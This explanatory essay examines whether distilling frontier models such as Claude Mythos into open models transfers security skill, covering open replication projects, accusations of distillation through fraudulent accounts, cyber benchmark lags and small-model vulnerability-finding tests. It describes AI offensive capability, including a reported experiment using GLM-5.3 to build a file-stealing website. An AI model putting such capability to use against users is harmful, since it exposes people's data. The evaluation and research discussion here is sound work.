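Several small open models released in 2026 are named after Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for finding thousands of previously unknown flaws. To show that distillation works, the developers of such a model would need to identify a frontier model as its teacher and compare it with its base model on tasks absent from the training data.

The first model from RealMythos, a project to reconstruct Mythos in public, was *pocwriter-v1*, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. According to SourcePulse's *RealMythos*, it was trained on 6,159 records that reason about known flaws in C and C++ code. SourcePulse doesn't identify who or what wrote the reasoning and gives no test scores. The records are written analyses, and the project was still preparing to collect recorded sessions. Its developers warn that this early version may invent vulnerabilities. Li, W and colleagues'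 *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a later project with the same leader, fine-tuned three open models on 164,269 sessions and improved their CyberGym results by 23.76% on average.

OpenMythos may not be a distilled model. Its developers built it for a hackathon by training on about 1,840 security papers and records of known vulnerabilities, then using RL with another model to check the answers. Reduxdev's *OpenMythos01* lists the base model as Qwen3.6-27B and has a placeholder for the model description, to be filled in after the hackathon.

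The evidence for a frontier teacher is stronger for Mythoseek. Its developer, Merlin Research, says it trained the model first on a frontier model's traces and then with RL, but doesn't name the teacher. Featherless' *Mythoseek* (2026) gives the starting model as DeepSeek V4 Pro-Qwen3.5 9B Distilled. Because that model was already distilled, even a large gain over ordinary Qwen would not show what the new traces added.

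Merlin Research reports that Mythoseek scored 62%, 34%, 12% and 3% on CyberGym at four levels of assistance, but gives no score for the starting model. It compares these results with 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, which had one attempt per task while Mythoseek had four. A score of 62% in four independent attempts could mean a single-attempt score anywhere from about 21% to 62%. CyberGym's own levels give the agent more information as the number rises, but Mythoseek's scores fall, so Merlin Research probably defined its levels differently.

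Only one of these releases names Anthropic's models as its teachers. Empero AI's *Qwythos-9B-Claude-Mythos-5-1M-GGUF* describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained on more than 500 million tokens of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable traces. It describes the chain of thought as generated in-house, so the reasoning the student learned from may not have been Claude's.

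## What comparisons of open and closed models show about distillation

Few controlled studies pair a large student with a frontier teacher, so people often judge distillation by the open models that companies release. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Developers of open models trained them on the outputs of frontier models.
2. Those open models now come close to frontier models on security tasks.
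3. Distillation therefore passes on a frontier model's skill at security.

Open models come close to closed models on some security tests, and there is some evidence that several developers of open models collected frontier outputs. This does not show that fine-tuning on those outputs transferred specialised reasoning, because the developers could have reached the same level in other ways.

### Did developers train on frontier outputs?

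Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
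| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Security isn't on the list, and Anthropic didn't allege that anyone had collected vulnerability analyses. The data could still have helped, because coding and tool use are useful in security work. The amounts are also large enough to matter. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would make about 113,000 agent sessions at 30 exchanges each, nearly a hundred times as many as Lbath and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4-mini.

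Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. These details make the accusation plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't release the underlying data.

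Anthropic could also see only what the companies requested, not how they used the answers. Some requests had little to do with imitation. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly had Claude grade answers for use in RL. A student trained that way benefits from Claude's judgement without copying its reasoning, so even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on a teacher's text.

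On 30 September 2026, OpenAI similarly accused people working on behalf of Moonshot of being responsible for a core part of a campaign to extract reasoning from its models. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and said it was withholding further details for security reasons.

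Whoever was responsible, this campaign can explain little about Moonshot's best-known model, Kimi K3, because the activity OpenAI describes began at a low level on 1 July and peaked after K3's release. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, dates the release to 16 July.

The White House had already accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead (Shen, *AI experts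 blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

Moonshot's staff denied that K3 was a copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, said on 21 July that K3's performance came from an original architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also used some distilled data. Another employee, Randy Xia, pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

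Xia's dates are a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against a late round of fine-tuning, which can be quick. The reply also depends on nobody at Moonshot having had access to Fable before 1 July.

China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, as CSET notes. In September, American security agencies warned about six Chinese companies, and the ministry replied that the claims had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. On 10 September, Anthropic published a longer report, this time accusing DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of misusing user data, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports.

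Some Chinese developers probably collected a great deal of output from frontier models, but there is no public information on how much of it went into any released model.

### How close open models come on security

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the distance between open and closed models in months. It looks for an earlier closed model that does about as well as a given open model and counts the time between their releases. These are the July 2026 results from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*:

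| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (similar) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (similar) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (similar) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (better than V4-Pro) | over 7 months |

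The 70 tasks test particular skills, such as exploiting a flaw, analysing a compiled program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen of them need only a general technical background, while eight would normally need at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The simulated network has no active defenders and requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the general ability to sustain a long task. AISI also treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than separate tasks.

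*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a similar estimate, putting an earlier model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind closed models. The estimate compares models by how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in skill if closed models have just improved quickly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and only matched models from before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at security when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest American models.

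GLM-5.3 apparently closed much of that distance within months. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that Anthropic warned it rivalled Mythos at hacking. Lambert (2026) agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that it crossed the threshold Mythos had set. He describes an experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it.

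Whether open models "come close" still depends on the test, as Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench showed.

The accusations and the best security results also mostly concern different companies. Anthropic's February post doesn't name Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Anyone who cites GLM-5.3 as proof that distillation works would first have to show that Z.ai trained it on frontier outputs.

### Other explanations for a short lag

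A model could be four months behind the frontier because its developer trained on frontier outputs, or because its developer worked independently but started slightly later. The lag would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Open developers have also improved other parts of their training. Moonshot says that changes to K3's architecture made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its predecessor, K2. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's security skill to more RL in software projects. The White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips as well as distillation, and if it did, the extra computing power could account for part of K3's performance.

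Open models do not appear to be closer to the frontier on security than on general capability, as they might be if developers had copied security skill in particular. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months on its index of general capability. Lags on security tests are about the same or longer. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but it fits the idea that security skill mostly improved along with general ability.

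Z.ai is less likely to have copied Mythos directly for GLM-5.3, because Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations and Z.ai probably had little opportunity to collect its outputs in bulk. Z.ai could still have learned from other closed models, including ones that were easier to access.

The companies that make closed models disagree about how much of their rivals' progress distillation explains. Anthropic says that its rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It supports export controls on chips, and this explanation helps it answer people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. According to Li, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, accepted that distillation couldn't produce K3's performance. Ball was criticising open-weight models at the time, so the concession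 did not help his argument.

A podcast guest quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that distillation matters less and less as training shifts to RL. If distillation were enough, he says, any developer could easily catch up with GLM or K3 by fine-tuning on their outputs, and this hasn't happened. His argument is persuasive for overall ability, since anyone can download an open model and generate as much text as they like. It is less persuasive for a single skill, because when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 on GLM 5.2's sessions, the fine-tuned model did better than GLM 5.2 on CyberGym. Distillation could also give RL a better starting point.

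Lambert has called distillation a standard technique, and neither Anthropic nor the Chinese Commerce Ministry disputes that it is widespread. If nearly every developer distils from some model, sometimes a larger one of its own, then a successful developer's use of distillation is weak evidence that it caused the success.

### A comparison that could settle it

The comparison that CNAS described, between one baseline trained with and without distilled data, would be more informative with two extra copies. The scores here are invented:

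| Copy | Fine-tuning data | RL | Score on new security tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No | 20 |
| B | None | Yes | 50 |
| C | Its own successful sessions | Yes | 56 |
| D | A frontier model's successful sessions | Yes | 60 |

Of the 40-point improvement from copy A to copy D, RL alone produced 30 points (copy B), the model could have gained another 6 by learning from its own successes (copy C), and the frontier teacher added only 4. People outside the company would see only copy D and perhaps an older model similar to copy A, so they might credit distillation with the whole improvement.

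The copies would need the same amount of fine-tuning text and RL, and the same tools and token budget in the test. The tasks should be newer than all of the training data. Each copy would also need several runs, since a difference of 4 points could easily be chance.

A developer could make this comparison by varying only the later training stages of one pretrained model, without pretraining a frontier model four times. OpenAI's experiment with summaries and full traces came close to this design, but apparently had no equivalent of copy B.

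### What small models could already do

Discussions of open models and security often omit Copy A, even though it is the cheapest to test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented several flaws that the model had found in widely used software. AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, gave the code behind two of these flaws to eight cheap models, most of them open. Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

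One flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, resembles the `set_name` example. A function copies a credential of up to 400 bytes, without checking its length, into a space with only 96 bytes left. AISLE gave the models this function and told them the length came from a network packet. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The other flaw, in OpenBSD, depends on how the program compares very large numbers. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully worked it out. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

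GPT-OSS, Kimi K2, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in 2025, so they can't have learned to find the FreeBSD flaw from Mythos. If someone had fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on Mythos's outputs and then shown that it found this flaw, the result would have looked like clear evidence of transfer, even though the original model could already find it. These models are a baseline only for what Mythos could have added, not for distillation in general, because DeepSeek's pretraining data, for instance, included answers from OpenAI's models.

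After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort tested six of the models three times on each version:

| Model | Vulnerable version flagged | Patched version cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

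Together, the models had a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 67%, which gives a discrimination of 33 points. The most common reason they gave for flagging the patched code was that the length might be negative and so pass the new check. The length cannot be negative, because the program stores it as an unsigned number. The sample is a single function, and Fort thinks the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for flaws, so the exact rates mean little. But the models clearly found it much easier to detect the FreeBSD flaw than to recognise that it had been fixed.

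### Does isolating the code spoil the test?

Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by choosing the right function. In the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack and AISLE's to telling a needle from a single straw. The OpenBSD prompt also told the models to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is the key to that flaw. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search.

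The results weaken without this help. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* describes an experiment in which Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, gave open and closed models tools and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the two files that contained the flaws. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Vidoc Security got a better result with two of the same models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided each file into parts, and separate agents then examined each part. There were 42 parts in the FreeBSD file. These are the results over three runs:

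| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in all 3 | Found in all 3 |
| Botan (checking certificates) | Found in all 3 | Found in all 3 |
| OpenBSD | Found in all 3 | Found in none |
| FFmpeg (video) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption) | Partial | Partial |

Semgrep and Vidoc probably got such different results on FreeBSD because of how they organised the search. Comparisons of open and closed models must therefore also hold constant the software around the model. Vidoc tested two models, both large and closed, so its test doesn't provide a baseline for small open models. It also reports no runs on patched code.

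AISLE later tried to answer the objection with a scanner that searches a whole codebase. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, small models using the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone choosing the function for them. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* replies that the scanner's prompt contains a checklist of common mistakes, one of which matches the FreeBSD flaw, and that AISLE doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again.

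AISLE concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model, but it has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a system. Vidoc sells one too. Neither company tested whether the models it used could build a working exploit, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that both leave open the possibility that Mythos is better at this.

### Counting only new successes

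The isolation objection is a serious problem for the claim that small models can match Mythos. It matters less for judging distillation, as long as the student gets the same help before and after training, because the test is then whether the student solves tasks it used to fail.

All of these models could already flag the vulnerable FreeBSD function in AISLE's test, so flagging it after distillation would not be evidence of improvement. GPT-OSS-20b failed all three times to recognise the patched version as safe, so a distilled version that did so while still flagging the vulnerable function would be more informative.

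Testing the student before fine-tuning can also show that it has little to learn from the teacher. Fort gave over 25 models a short Java program that appears to put a user's input into a database query but discards it. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek-R1 correctly recognised that nobody could exploit the program, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20b on answers to such questions from either of the models that failed might have made it worse.

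One attempt at each task before training and one after are not enough to show whether training helped. Even without training, a model that solves each of 100 tasks half the time will solve about 25 on the second attempt that it failed on the first, and fail about 25 that it had solved. Researchers should therefore run each task several times and subtract the newly failed tasks from the newly solved ones.

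A real gain shows that the training helped, but not that the teacher's skill was the reason. The best available check is a student trained on its own successful sessions, like copy C or the one in Lbath and colleagues' study.
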